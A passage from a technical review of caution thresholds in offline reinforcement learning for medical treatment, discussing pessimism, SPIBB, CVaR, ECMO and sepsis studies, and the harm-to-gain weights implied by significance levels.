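| Threshold on the uncorrected null probability | Average gain per decision |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.30 |
| 0.1 | −0.03 |
| 0.05 | +0.010 |
| 0.02 | +0.019 |
| 0.01 | +0.015 |
| 0.001 | +0.004 |

Tightening the threshold to about 0.02 improves the average and makes harmful departures rarer. Tightening it further continues to prevent harm but lowers the average. A method with the correct prior would get the same 0.019 at α = 0.5, with no extra caution. Moderate strictness therefore raises the average only by correcting for the wrong prior, and beyond that point raising the average conflicts with preventing harm.

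The error can also remain after an attempt to correct it. *When Can You Trust Offline Evaluation of Equal-Cost Top-k Allocation?* (2026) compares two ways of using held-out data. Refitting only the outcome model doesn't remove the error, because the policy was still chosen based on errors that happened to favor it. Relearning the policy without the held-out cases does remove it, but the result then describes the learning procedure rather than the one policy that a hospital would deploy.

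If this explanation is right, a method that controls overestimation another way should gain little from a penalty. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (Ni, Derman and colleagues, 2025) introduces such a method, NEUBAY, which trains 100 models of the environment and maximises the average reward across them. Overestimation builds up mainly in the learned value added at the end of each simulated episode, so NEUBAY simulates for much longer than usual, often 64 to 512 steps. With a discount factor of 0.99, the value added after 256 steps has a weight of only 8%. A simulation stops early if the models disagree more than they do anywhere in the recorded data.

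Ni and colleagues then added a penalty on uncertainty, with weight λ.

| Benchmark | λ = 0 | λ = 0.04 | λ = 0.2 | λ = 1 | λ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D4RL robots, 12 datasets | 80.1 | 79.8 | 80.4 | 73.1 | 57.4 |
| NeoRL robots, 9 datasets | 64.7 | 61.5 | 59.8 | 58.3 | 42.5 |

None of the penalties raised the average noticeably, and large ones lowered it a lot. When the researchers instead stopped the simulations much earlier and used no penalty, severe overestimation returned and the D4RL average fell to 22.5.

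The comparison somewhat favours λ = 0, because Ni and colleagues had tuned the other settings for the version without a penalty. The effect of a penalty also varied widely between datasets. On one dataset from a mediocre policy, a penalty raised the score from 54.2 to 105.8, while heavy penalties significantly lowered scores on six of eight low-quality datasets. The best conservative method still had higher averages on both benchmarks, at 83.6 and 73.3.

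Another advantage of NEUBAY is that its policy takes into account what has happened since deployment, so it can try an unfamiliar action and stop if the results are poor. A hospital might not be able to use this advantage, because it would mean experimenting on patients.

### When pessimism is the best rule

Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms*, compared pessimistic, neutral and optimistic rules for a single choice between several actions. Each rule picks the action with the highest value of

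average result + c/√n,

where n is the number of records of that action. A negative c is pessimistic, zero is neutral and a positive c is optimistic.

None of the three rules is clearly better than the others in worst-case regret, the largest possible shortfall. For any c within a certain range, this regret is close to the minimum that any rule can achieve. That minimum depends mainly on the action with the fewest records, which could be the best or the worst, and adjusting the estimates cannot determine which.

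In particular situations the rules perform very differently.

| Rule | Performs well when |
|---|---|
| Pessimistic | at least one good action has many records |
| Optimistic | there is a good action, and every action worse than it has many records |
| Neutral | a good action and every action worse than it have many records |

In simulations with two actions, pessimism and optimism each did better half the time. With more actions, pessimism did better more often, because it needs only one good action with many records. If chance decides which actions have many records, the pessimistic rule has the better guarantee with a probability of at least 1 − 1/k for k actions, or at least 96% for the 25 doses in the sepsis studies. The probability is higher when the records come from competent doctors, since they mostly use good treatments. But if the records come from poor practice and the good treatments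 are the rare ones, optimism does better.

Xiao and colleagues also prove that for any rule, there is some problem where its shortfall is arbitrarily many times that of a rule suited to the problem. They therefore justify pessimism by comparing its shortfall with the difficulty of estimating the best action's value. The pessimistic rule picks the action with the highest lower bound. If every estimate is within its margin of error, the true value of that action is at least the best action's lower bound, which is at most twice the best action's margin of error below its true value. So if the records show the best treatment's survival rate to within 2 percentage points, the pessimistic choice is at most 4 points worse, however poor the records of the other treatments are.

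Petrik, Tennenholtz and Ghavamzadeh (2023), in *Bayesian Regret Minimization in Offline Bandits*, argue against pessimism when the posterior is correct. Suppose the usual treatment's value is known exactly, and nine independent alternatives each have an expected gain of 1.6 standard deviations. Each alternative then has a probability of about 0.055 of being no better than the usual treatment. A policy at α = 0.05 therefore keeps the usual treatment, and its expected shortfall from the best of the nine is 3.1 standard deviations. Switching to any one of the nine would reduce the shortfall to 1.5. In the paper's simulations, adding a penalty of any weight did no better than leaving it out. The paper accepts that pessimism suits a user who wants to maximise a low quantile of the reward, which is the aim of the percentile criterion.

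Later work has mostly narrowed the conditions under which pessimism helps. Chernozhukov, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Learning with Confidence*, subtract k standard errors from each policy's estimated value. With k = 0, their bound on the shortfall depends on the largest standard error of any policy. With a large enough k, it depends on the smallest standard error among the best policies. The penalty therefore helps most when some policies have much more precise estimates than others, as when a few treatments are common and the rest are rare.

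*Balancing optimism and pessimism in offline-to-online learning* (2025) considers systems that keep learning after deployment. In that setting, an optimistic rule achieves the best possible worst-case regret, while a pessimistic one can do badly if the best action had the fewest records. A textbook, *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026), still teaches pessimism as the basic principle for fixed records and rules out optimism. Xiao and colleagues' results support pessimism for records that competent doctors produced, but not as a general rule.

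### Thresholds that more data does not relax

More records reduce the expected value lost by setting a strict α, but not the expected value lost by setting a strict tail level.

Suppose the number of days at home is roughly normally distributed under two treatments. The usual treatment has a well-known average and a standard deviation of 20 days, and the new one has a standard deviation of 22 days. With 100 patients on the new treatment and no prior, a test at α = 0.05 requires an average gain of 3.6 days. CVaR over patients at q = 0.1 requires about 3.5 days, to make up for the wider spread. With 10,000 patients, the test requires only 0.36 days, while CVaR still requires 3.5. Only raising q lowers the CVaR requirement, for example to 1.6 days at q = 0.5.

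*Risk-Sensitive Mission Planning for Multi-Target On-Orbit Inspection via Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows a lasting trade-off of this kind in planning inspections of objects in orbit. It penalises the variance of the return instead of setting a tail level, and keeps the environment and reward the same. As the penalty weight rose from 0 to 0.1 and then 0.3, the mean return fell from 8.96 to 7.84 and then 6.66. Raising the weight from 0.1 to 0.3 also increased the lower decile of returns from 0.02 to 2.42 and reduced the probability of a loss from 10% to 7.5%. The learned policies achieved 94% to 96% of the highest mean available at their level of variance, so better training could have recovered only a small part of the lost return.

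### Measuring risk and return in policy selection

A hospital or company may use off-policy evaluation only to draw up a shortlist, then try the k most promising policies in practice and keep the best. Some of those trials could do harm. Kiyohara, Kishimoto and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Assessing and Benchmarking Risk-Return Tradeoff of Off-Policy Evaluation*, designed a measure for this process by adapting the Sharpe ratio, which investors use to compare an asset's return with its risk:

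SharpeRatio@k = (value of the best policy on the shortlist − value of the baseline) / standard deviation of the values on the shortlist.

SharpeRatio@k scores the evaluation method that produced the shortlist. In one example, two methods have the same average error, rank the policies equally well and put the same policy first. The first underestimates good policies, while the second overestimates bad ones and so includes worse policies in its shortlist. The usual measures give the two methods the same score, but SharpeRatio@k gives the first a higher score.

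Kiyohara and colleagues compared standard evaluation methods on seven simulated control tasks, with ten trials each. The best method under SharpeRatio@5 differed from the best under rank correlation in 36 of the 70 trials, under mean squared error in 42, and under regret, which considers only the top-ranked policy, in 59. Doubly robust estimators, which many researchers regard as more advanced, did not consistently beat simpler ones. On one task, the best method also changed with the number of policies shortlisted.

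The disagreements show that the choice of measure matters, but not that SharpeRatio@k is the right one. It treats any spread as risk, including spread among good policies. If the baseline has a value of 10, a shortlist with values of 10.5, 11 and 11.5 scores 3.7, while one with values of 11, 14 and 20 scores only 2.7, even though each of its policies is better than the corresponding one in the first.

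In another of their examples, the measure ranks a conservative evaluation method above random selection when the baseline is weak, but below it when the baseline is strong. Random selection is more likely to find a policy that beats a strong baseline, but a hospital with good doctors also has the most to lose from trying policies at random. The ratio doesn't account for this potential loss because its denominator doesn't depend on the baseline.

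SharpeRatio@k also requires the true value of every policy on the shortlist, so researchers can calculate it in a simulation but not from a hospital's records. Chernozhukov and colleagues' approach needs only each policy's estimated value and standard error. They plot these against each other and keep the policies that no other policy beats on both. Raising k moves the choice along this frontier towards policies with more precise estimates.

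They applied this to 14 American social programmes, using estimates from randomised trials of the benefit per dollar of net public spending. Among programmes for younger people, and separately among those for older people, picking the highest estimate would put the whole budget into one programme, while splitting it between several gave a more precise estimate of the benefit. Their own rule sets k so that the chosen policy's lower bound holds with a stated probability, even though the policy was chosen using the same data. But the frontier shows only how precisely the records measure each average, so two policies at the same point on it can leave very different numbers of people badly off.

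## Evidence from clinical data

Clinical studies of caution thresholds rely on off-policy evaluation, so they test the method of estimation as much as the threshold.

### A count threshold for children on life support

Golivand Darvishvand and colleagues varied the count threshold N∧ using about 6,200 hours of records from 78 children on ECMO, in which a machine takes over the work of the heart or lungs. Each hour, the policy can raise, lower or leave unchanged each of four controls: the flow of blood through the machine, the flow of oxygen, the machine's oxygen concentration and the ventilator's oxygen concentration.

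The reward has two parts. The first rises when blood pressure, blood oxygen and other measurements move towards target ranges that doctors chose. The second subtracts 5 points for a first abnormal neurological assessment and 5 to 10 for a new or persistent injury, and adds 5 for a recovery.

The method combines fitted Q-iteration with SPIBB's rule. It groups hours in which the children were in a similar condition into 100 clusters and counts how often doctors made each adjustment in each cluster. The researchers compared the method with fitted Q-iteration without a threshold and with a model that only imitates the doctors. They trained on two thirds of the children and evaluated on the remaining third, and did this three times so that each child was in the evaluation group once.

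| Policy | Estimated value | Disagreement with doctors | Balance score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No threshold | −0.18 ± 0.28 | 68% | 0.47 |
| N∧ = 5 | −3.04 ± 0.20 | 20% | 0.65 |
| N∧ = 10 | −3.56 ± 0.13 | 11% | 0.63 |
| N∧ = 15 | −3.56 ± 0.14 | 9% | 0.63 |
| Imitation | −4.32 ± 0.56 | 6% | 0.50 |

Raising N∧ from 5 to 10 nearly halved the policy's disagreement with the doctors and lowered its estimated value by 0.52. Raising it to 15 reduced disagreement slightly more without lowering the estimated value further. The threshold therefore controls how far the policy departs from the doctors' decisions, but these figures are little evidence of whether the departures would help the children.

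### What the ECMO figures measure

How often a policy disagrees with doctors does not measure how much harm it would cause. Doctors leave the controls alone in most hours, so a policy that never adjusted anything would have low disagreement, even if it did nothing while a child's oxygen was falling. The policy without a threshold disagreed with the doctors 68% of the time, close to the 67% expected from picking one of the three options at random.

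The estimated values come from fitted Q-evaluation, which trains a model to predict the total reward under a given policy. The evaluation used the same children's records as the policy's training, and the same type of model with the same settings. If the model overrates an adjustment while learning the policy, it will probably do so again when evaluating it. The estimate uses only the starting condition of the children in the evaluation group, not what happened to them afterwards, so the three-fold validation can't show whether the predictions are right.

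The estimates also cover only about the first ten hours of treatment, although the average record lasts 80. Each round of fitted Q-evaluation extends the prediction by one step, which is an hour here, and the researchers ran ten rounds. A brain injury that appears on the third day therefore hardly affects the estimates.

Even within those hours, the difference of 0.52 between N∧ = 5 and N∧ = 10 is hard to interpret, because it could mean either one fewer new injury in every ten children or slightly better blood pressure and no fewer injuries.

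The gain of 1.28 over imitation at N∧ = 5 also doesn't measure improvement over the baseline policy. Where evidence is weak, the method falls back on this baseline, which is based on how often doctors chose each action in a given cluster. The imitation policy in the table is a different model, and the study doesn't report the value of the baseline or the average reward that the doctors achieved.

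N∧ counts hours rather than children. Two thirds of the records are spread over 100 clusters, so each cluster holds about 42 hours on average. If doctors raised one child's oxygen flow five times in similar conditions, that child's records alone could meet the threshold of 5. The method also counts and evaluates each control separately, so it never checks whether the records support changing several at once.

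Differences in record length cause a further problem. The researchers kept only the first 48 hours for children whose neurological assessments stayed normal, but everything up to the last assessment for children with persistent or worsening injury. The later hours therefore come largely from injured children, which may make doctors' late treatment adjustments look more harmful than they are.

The balance score is meant to combine value and closeness to the doctors in one number:

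S = 2VA / (V + A).

V is the estimated value and A is agreement with the doctors, each rescaled so that the lowest result in the comparison is 0 and the highest is 1. The score therefore depends on which other policies are in the comparison. The study set the scale using the extreme results for individual controls and folds. The next table shows the effect of using the averages in the first table instead, and of then adding a useless policy with a value of −10 and 50% disagreement.

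| Scale | N∧ = 5 | N∧ = 10 | N∧ = 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| As published | 0.65 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| Set by the averages | 0.44 | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| Set by the averages, with the useless policy added | 0.74 | 0.77 | 0.78 |

Adding a policy that nobody would use changes the best threshold from 5 to 15, so the published lead of 0.02 is no reason to prefer N∧ = 5. Golivand Darvishvand and colleagues say that neither estimated value nor agreement with doctors establishes benefit or safety.

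### Several outcomes, none worse than before

The ECMO reward adds physiological stability and brain injury together, so a policy could improve one at the expense of the other. Satija, Pineau and colleagues (2021), in *Multi-Objective SPIBB*, designed a method to prevent this. The user gives each outcome a weight. In every state, the method looks for the action probabilities with the highest weighted value, subject to two limits. The policy must stay within Soft-SPIBB's budget ε for changing the baseline. And for each outcome k, the changes must not lower the estimated value:

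Σ over actions of π(a|s) × [Q_k(s, a) − V_k(s)] ≥ 0,

where Q_k and V_k are the baseline policy's estimated values for that outcome. Suppose an action gains 3 points on one outcome and loses 1 on another. With equal weights, a method that only adds up the outcomes would accept it. This method would reject it unless it could offset the loss with another action in the same state.

In simulations on 100 random grids, the agent had to reach a goal quickly and avoid pits. The method did worse than the baseline on either outcome in fewer than 10% of runs, the allowed rate. Adding up the outcomes without the limits often failed, no matter how much data was available.

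The researchers then used the records of 20,954 sepsis patients, with the AI Clinician's states and doses. The first outcome was survival, scored +100 or −100. The second, which did not measure health, was a 10-point penalty each time the policy chose a treatment that doctors had used fewer than ten times in that state. The table shows estimates from one of their two evaluation methods. A lower rare-treatment score means fewer rare treatments.

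| Weights (survival, avoiding rare treatments) | Method | Survival score | Rare-treatment score |
|---|---|---|---|
| – | Doctors | 64.8 | 13.6 |
| 1, 0 | Weights only | 97.7 | 27.6 |
| 1, 0 | Outcome limits, no budget | 91.6 | 15.2 |
| 1, 0 | Multi-objective SPIBB | 66.1 | 13.4 |
| 1, 1 | Weights only | 87.2 | 2.4 |
| 1, 1 | Outcome limits, no budget | 86.8 | 2.5 |
| 1, 1 | Multi-objective SPIBB | 86.8 | 2.5 |
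| 0, 1 | Weights only | 58.3 | 0.04 |
| 0, 1 | Outcome limits, no budget | 76.1 | 0.07 |
| 0, 1 | Multi-objective SPIBB | 76.1 | 0.07 |

Multi-objective SPIBB scored at least as well as the doctors on both outcomes with every set of weights, while using the weights alone gave a worse score on one outcome in two of the three cases.

However, multi-objective SPIBB scored lower on survival when survival was the only objective (66.1) than when the objectives had equal weights (86.8). The equal-weight policy also met both limits, so optimizing for survival alone should have found that policy or a better one. The likely explanation is the budget ε, which the researchers tuned on validation data. With the second and third sets of weights, the results match those of the method without a budget, which suggests that ε was too loose to have any effect. The rows therefore seem to differ in how tightly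 ε constrained the policy, as well as in weights.

The survival scores are also implausibly high. Ignoring the small effect of discounting, a score of 64.8 means that about 18% of patients died, and 86.8 means about 7%. Satija and colleagues warn against taking these estimates as evidence that the policies are ready for use. Their theoretical guarantee, like Soft-SPIBB's, is too loose to help, because even ε = 0.01 allows a loss of 100 points here.

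Other results don't depend on a fitted model of the disease. In 722 of the 750 states, doctors most often gave no vasopressor. A standard algorithm recommended one in 562 of those states, while multi-objective SPIBB with equal weights recommended one in 93. This is good evidence that the method avoids the aggressive doses that algorithms can recommend based on small samples, though the comparison again measures how closely the method matches the doctors.

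Satija and colleagues also tried deleting the records of every treatment that doctors had used fewer than 100 times in a state. The standard algorithm's survival score fell to 11.3, far below the doctors' 66.0. Keeping the records and penalising the rare treatments gave a score of 86.8. A strict count threshold can therefore hurt performance if it discards records, but SPIBB's threshold does not discard them.

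*A Unified Benchmark for Dynamic Medical Treatment Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a later test with simulated patients, found that effectiveness and safety do not always improve together. This finding supports measuring the two separately, as multi-objective SPIBB does, but with a second outcome that matters to patients.

### Warning doctors about patients at risk

A threshold can also be used to determine when to raise an alarm, while doctors choose the treatment. In *Risk Sensitive Dead-end Identification in Safety-Critical Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Killian, Parbhoo and Ghassemi (2023) tried to detect "dead ends", states from which a patient will die regardless of treatment.

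Their system uses one network to estimate the distribution of a score that is −1 if the patient dies and 0 otherwise, and a second network for a score that is +1 if the patient survives. For each of 25 treatments, it calculates the CVaR of each score at tail level q over the possible courses of the illness. It flags the patient if the median CVaR across treatments falls below a set threshold on both scores. An earlier version, from 2021, used the mean score instead of CVaR.

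The researchers trained the system on intensive-care records of sepsis patients and tested it on 1,070 survivors and 167 patients who died. Its alarms came about ten hours earlier on average than the older version's, and up to 25 hours before death.

Earlier warnings alone are weak evidence, because a system that flagged everyone on arrival would give the earliest warnings. Lowering q also produces earlier warnings, by flagging patients at lower risk. If a patient's probability of death is p, the CVaR of the first score is −p/q, or −1 if p is above q. With a flag threshold of −0.5, the system would flag patients whose risk of death is at least 50% at q = 1, but at least 5% at q = 0.1. When an outcome has only two possible results, lowering q therefore has the same effect as loosening the flag threshold. The system also flagged survivors earlier, by about as much as it did patients who died.

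A fairer comparison uses the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is roughly the probability that a patient who died had a higher risk score than one who survived. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance. Averaged over the values of q, the older version had an AUC of 0.66 and the new one 0.79. Most of this gain did not require CVaR, since adding only a penalty against overrating rarely seen treatments raised the older version to 0.77.

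The next table gives a rough idea of what these scores mean in practice. It assumes that risk scores are normally distributed with the same spread among survivors and patients who died.

| Survivors flagged, of 1,070 | Deaths flagged by the older version, of 167 | Deaths flagged by the new version, of 167 | Share of the new version's flags that precede a death |
|---|---|---|---|
| 107 | 41 | 75 | 41% |
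| 268 | 78 | 114 | 30% |
| 482 | 114 | 141 | 23% |

From the first row to the last, the new version catches 66 more of the patients who died and raises 375 more false alarms. Whether that is worthwhile depends on what doctors do after an alarm. An extra examination is a small burden, but if doctors took a flag to mean that treatment was hopeless, a false alarm could lead to a death. Killian and colleagues say that hospitals should never use the system on its own to deny treatment. The records can't confirm that any patient was in a dead end, since they show who died but not who could have lived with different care.

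### A penalty weight in diabetes and sepsis

The largest of these studies on chronic illness, *Deep Offline Reinforcement Learning for Real-World Treatment Optimization Applications* (Nambiar, Ghosh and colleagues, 2023), used data from 1.3 million clinic visits by 71,863 people with type 2 diabetes in Singapore. At each visit, the policy chose among 13 options, such as increasing a dose or adding a drug. It earned 1 point if blood sugar was on target at the next visit, and lost 2 points for severe low blood sugar and 4 for complications or death.

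They trained policies with conservative Q-learning, which penalises high value estimates for actions that are rare in the records. A larger penalty weight makes the policy more cautious. They also checked the policies against four safety rules, including one against starting metformin-type drugs in patients with very poor kidney function. The table shows averages over three random splits of the patients. "Intensified" is the share of visits with high blood sugar at which the policy increased treatment.

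| Policy | Agreement with doctors | Estimated value | Intensified | Compliance with the least-followed rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 100% | −6.7 ± 3.5 | 40% | 98.1% |
| Weight 1.0 | 62.5% | 3.7 ± 1.0 | 38% | 98.7% |
| Weight 0.5 | 64.3% | 3.6 ± 0.8 | 40% | 98.9% |
| Weight 0.1 | 50.7% | 5.5 ± 1.0 | 58% | 98.4% |
| Standard algorithm, no penalty | 1.5% | −3.1 ± 1.6 | 98% | 88.1% |

Halving the penalty weight from 1.0 to 0.5 changed almost nothing. At 0.1, the policy intensified treatment much more often, and its estimated value rose. With no penalty, the estimate fell sharply. This pattern fits the earlier model, in which moderate strictness gave the best average, but three splits with such wide spreads are weak evidence.

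A lower weight may also suit this illness. Doctors made no change at about half of the visits where blood sugar was above target, which Nambiar and colleagues suggest may reflect short consultations or limited expertise. A policy that stays close to the doctors' decisions repeats their omissions. When the researchers made rarely used treatments count for more in the training data, intensification rose as high as 76%, though compliance with one of the safety rules dropped to 93%.

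The rules are easy to enforce, because the policy can pick the best option they allow. Enforcing them raised the standard algorithm's agreement with the doctors only from 1.5% to 1.6%, so a policy can obey every listed rule and still treat almost every patient differently from the doctors.

The estimated value of the doctors' own care may be unreliable. Each split had about 14,000 test patients, so a plain average of their recorded results would barely vary between splits, but the reported figure varied by 3.5. Nambiar and colleagues used weighted importance sampling for the doctors as well as for the learned policies, and their formulas appear to give the most weight to patients whose doctors made unlikely choices. This weighting may explain part of the large apparent gains over the doctors.

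In sepsis, the same methods showed no clear pattern. The estimates for weights between 0.1 and 1.0 ranged from 0.14 to 0.20, on a scale from −1 (every patient dies) to 1, with standard deviations of up to 0.09. The doctors' figure was 0.10. A later sepsis study, *Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment* (2026), also used conservative Q-learning but fixed the weight at 0.5, so it doesn't show how changing the weight affects results.

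### When a random policy wins

The sepsis estimates in that 2023 study depend on very few patients. The learned policies agreed with the doctors on about 30% of decisions, and the average history in the similar group of patients described earlier had 13 steps. If agreement at each step were independent, only two or three of about 3,800 test patients would match the policy at ten or more steps. To avoid weights of zero, the researchers gave the policy's preferred action a probability of 0.99 and left the remaining 0.01 for the others. Each extra match then multiplies a patient's weight by roughly a hundred or more, so the few closest matches largely determine the result.

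If one patient dominates the estimate and 80% of patients survive, almost any policy has an 80% chance of looking nearly perfect. This helps explain a finding in *Position* (Luo, Pan and colleagues, 2024), the main critical reassessment of reinforcement learning for treatment decisions. In more than 17,000 evaluations on sepsis records, a policy's apparent quality varied significantly with the evaluation method and with how researchers defined the states and rewards. Policies that chose treatments at random sometimes scored higher than the learned ones.

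Luo and colleagues also found that many studies never compare their policies with a random one or with plain imitation of the doctors. The studies also differ too much to compare, because they evaluate policies differently (with importance sampling, a fitted model or a doubly robust combination) and reward different outcomes, such as 90-day survival or changes in a clinical risk score. In their own tests, they rewarded survival to the end of the hospital stay, which is more closely tied to the treatment decisions. They also removed the amount of fluid given in the current four hours from the description of the patient, because that amount is part of what the policy has to decide.

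Luo and colleagues concluded that the field should continue but needs common standards for evaluation. Some later studies include the comparisons they found missing, though not as a direct reply to them. The 2026 sepsis study that fixed its penalty weight also tested a random policy and describes it as a lower bound on performance, but Luo and colleagues showed that a random policy may not be one. The 2026 benchmark with simulated patients avoids the difficulty because a simulation can show what each policy does, but its results depend on how closely the simulated patients resemble real ones.

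Fang, Liu and Gong (2024), in *Offline Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe-Critical Decision Making in Healthcare*, counted dangerous decisions directly. They looked at vasopressor doses above 0.75 micrograms per kilogram per minute, which earlier research links to higher mortality. Doctors gave such doses 2.3% of the time, and a standard learned policy recommended them 7.4% of the time. The policy also recommended changing the dose by more than 0.75 from one step to the next 21% of the time, compared with 2.5% for doctors.

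These counts don't require an estimate of the policy's value, and they are a closer measure of harm than disagreement is. Fang and colleagues report that their own method, which infers safety limits from the doctors' behaviour, reduced both rates to zero. But doctors do sometimes give these doses, presumably to patients in severe shock, and some of those patients might die under a policy that never does.

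The other measure uses a sample with equal numbers of patients who lived and died. It is the number of survivors among the half whose doses were closest to the policy's recommendations. It has the same weakness as other comparisons with recorded doses. A policy that never recommended vasopressors would match the patients who received none. Those patients were mostly less ill to begin with, so many of them survived.

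### Trials with patients

Only a trial can show what a learned policy does to patients, and few policies have been tested in one. *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning* (2026) lists earlier studies and how they tested their policies. Three of the studies ran a clinical trial as well as tests on past records. One policy controlled brain stimulation for Parkinson's disease, another adjusted treatment for type 2 diabetes in a proof-of-concept trial, and the third guided a digital therapy for incontinence after prostate surgery in a pilot study. A policy that set mechanical ventilators was tested only on past records, and two that dosed insulin for type 1 diabetes had gone no further than simulated trials.

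Nothing in the table indicates that any of the three trials compared different levels of caution. The clinical studies that did vary a threshold all used past records. No published trial, including those from 2025 and 2026, seems to have varied a caution threshold and measured what happened to patients.

Newer systems often combine several safeguards without such a test. *Reinforcement Learning enhanced Online Adaptive Clinical Decision Support* (2025) describes one that requests help when its uncertainty is high and blocks actions that break fixed clinical rules. The system was safe almost all the time in simulation, and the paper leaves studies with real users to future work.

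Zhao argues that more immediate and irreversible actions should require more evidence. By that standard, the three trials offer little support for using learned policies in intensive care. Doctors can turn down a brain stimulator or change an exercise programme if it doesn't help, but a few hours of the wrong vasopressor dose can kill a patient in shock.

Trials of thresholds would also have to be large. If 30% of children on ECMO suffered a brain injury at one value of N∧ and 25% at another, a trial would need about 2,500 children to detect the difference with 80% power and a 5% risk of a false alarm. The international ECMO registry recorded 2,394 paediatric cases in 2021. The policies for N∧ = 5 and N∧ = 10 would recommend the same thing in most hours, so the true difference between them is probably smaller, and a trial would need even more children.

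## Choosing a threshold

No trial shows which level of caution serves patients best, so a hospital has to choose one by deciding how much weight to give harms relative to gains. Every value of α implies such a weighting, even one chosen out of habit.

### The ratio that α implies

Suppose a departure from the baseline brings a gain G if the proposed action is better and a harm H if it isn't. If the null probability is p, the expected benefit is (1 − p)G − pH. This is positive when

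p < G / (G + H).

A user who wants the best expected result should therefore set α to G/(G + H), which means H/G = (1 − α)/α. At α = 0.05, this ratio is 19 to 1, so if the possible gain and harm are the same size, only someone who counts a harm 19 times as heavily as a gain should use 0.05.

This formula treats G and H as fixed amounts, but the size of an effect is usually uncertain too. Suppose the true gain has a normal posterior with mean d and standard deviation σ, and write z for d/σ. Averaging over the possibilities in which the action is better, and counting the others as zero, gives

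expected gain = σ [φ(z) + z Φ(z)],

where Φ is the cumulative distribution of the standard normal density φ. The expected gain minus the expected loss must equal d, so

expected loss = σ [φ(z) − z (1 − Φ(z))].

A user who weights losses w times as heavily as gains should depart when the expected gain is more than w times the expected loss. At α = 0.05, the cut-off is z = 1.64, where the expected gain is 1.67σ and the expected loss is 0.021σ, so the implied w is about 80.

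It is much higher than 19 because the harm at the cut-off is small as well as unlikely. If the action is worse, it is worse by only 0.42σ on average, compared with an average gain of 1.75σ if it is better.

Tetenov (2012), in *Statistical treatment choice based on asymmetric minimax regret criteria*, derived a similar weight without a prior. He compared an existing treatment whose results are known with a new one tried only on a sample. Type I regret is the expected loss from adopting a worse treatment, or the shortfall times the chance that the sample leads the user to adopt it. Type II regret is the expected loss from rejecting a better one. Tetenov multiplied the largest possible Type I regret by a weight K and chose the cut-off that minimizes the larger of the two regrets. According to Opocher (2026), in *Producing Policy Recommendations*, a one-sided test at the 5% level corresponds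 to K of about 102, and a test at 1% to about 970.

The first figure is easy to check. With a cut-off of 1.64 standard errors, Type I regret is largest when the new treatment is 0.41 standard errors worse. The test then adopts it 2% of the time, so the regret is 0.0082 standard errors. Type II regret is largest when the new treatment is 1.45 standard errors better. The test then rejects it 58% of the time, so the regret is 0.84 standard errors, which is 102 times as large. If the standard error is 2 survivors per hundred patients, the test keeps the expected loss from adopting a worse treatment below 0.02 survivors per hundred, but allows an expected loss of up to 1.7 per hundred from rejecting a better one.

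The same formulas give the other values in this table.

| α | Fixed gain and harm | Normal posterior | Tetenov's worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.2 | 4 | 8.5 | 9.7 |
| 0.1 | 9 | 28 | 34 |
| 0.05 | 19 | 80 | 102 |
| 0.01 | 99 | 690 | 970 |

The first column suits a harm of known size, such as a familiar side effect. The second suits uncertainty about how much a treatment changes the outcome, and it also applies to methods that subtract a multiple of the standard deviation from the estimated gain. Subtracting one standard deviation implies a weight of 13 to 1, and subtracting two implies about 240 to 1.

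### The case against significance tests

Few people would defend a weight of 102 to 1 if asked directly. Manski and Tetenov (2016), in *Sufficient trial size to inform clinical practice*, argue that hypothesis testing is at most loosely connected to choosing treatments well. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) restates their reasons. The theory of testing doesn't justify the conventional error rates. It accounts for how likely an error is but not how much it would harm patients. It also covers only two treatments, while doctors often choose among several.

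Manski and Tetenov prefer rules that minimise the largest possible regret. *Statistical inference for statistical decisions* (2019) describes their example of a trial with 145 patients on each of two treatments. If doctors adopt the treatment with more successes, the largest possible regret is 0.01, or one success per hundred patients. If they use a conventional test instead, it is 0.05. Regret is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of patients, so reducing the test's largest regret to 0.01 would take about 3,500 patients per treatment.

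The disagreement is mostly about weights. Armstrong, Kitagawa and Tetenov (2025), in *Statistical Decision Theory and Empirical Practice*, explain that a hypothesis test is a special case of decision theory. A test at the 50% level gives the same result as picking the treatment that did better.

Minimax regret can also lead to strange choices. Opocher describes an exact version for randomized trials whose outcomes are success or failure. Each treatment's score is its number of successes minus half its number of patients, and the rule picks the treatment with the higher score. Suppose chance puts 8 patients in a small subgroup on the new treatment and 22 on the usual one. If all 8 survive on the new treatment and 16 of 22 on the usual one, the scores are 4 and 5, so the rule keeps the usual treatment. A 5% test would barely allow the switch. If 3 of 8 survive on the new treatment and 9 of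 22 on the usual one, the scores are −1 and −2, so the rule adopts the new treatment even though it had the lower survival rate.

This happens with real data too. *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions* (2026) found 18 subgroups in which minimax regret withheld a treatment that a test would have provided, two at the 5% level and 16 at the 10% level. Many of these subgroups had unequal numbers on the two treatments. In most disagreements, though, the test was more cautious than minimax regret.

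### Three arguments for strict thresholds

One could reply to Manski and Tetenov that doctors have a stronger duty to avoid causing harm than to do good. This supports a weight above 1, but hardly one of 80 or 102. Experiments on loss aversion usually find that people weigh losses about twice as heavily as gains. With a normal posterior, a weight of 2 gives α = 0.39.

Tetenov later argued that conventional levels look too strict for loss aversion to explain, and offered another justification. A company knows more about its drug than the regulator does, and it profits from approval even if the drug is useless. *A model of multiple hypothesis testing* (2021) explains that the regulator can protect itself by setting the error rate so low that a company wouldn't expect to profit from testing a harmful drug. If a trial costs $10 million and approval is worth $200 million, an error rate of 5% is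 just low enough.

By this argument, offline policy learning would need much stricter levels, because a developer can test another policy on old records with almost no effort. A more sensible approach would be for a hospital to keep its test records from the developer and allow only one attempt.

The second reply is that the estimates aren't trustworthy. *Treatment Choice with Nonlinear Regret* (2022) points out that a rule based only on which treatment did better is sensitive to sampling error. When results are close, one patient can reverse the decision. The paper penalises the square of regret, so the recommended share of patients given the new treatment changes gradually with the results. It is 50% when the results are equal, 92% when the new treatment is one standard error better, and 98% at 1.64 standard errors. Opocher doubts that policymakers would assign treatments at random in this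 way.

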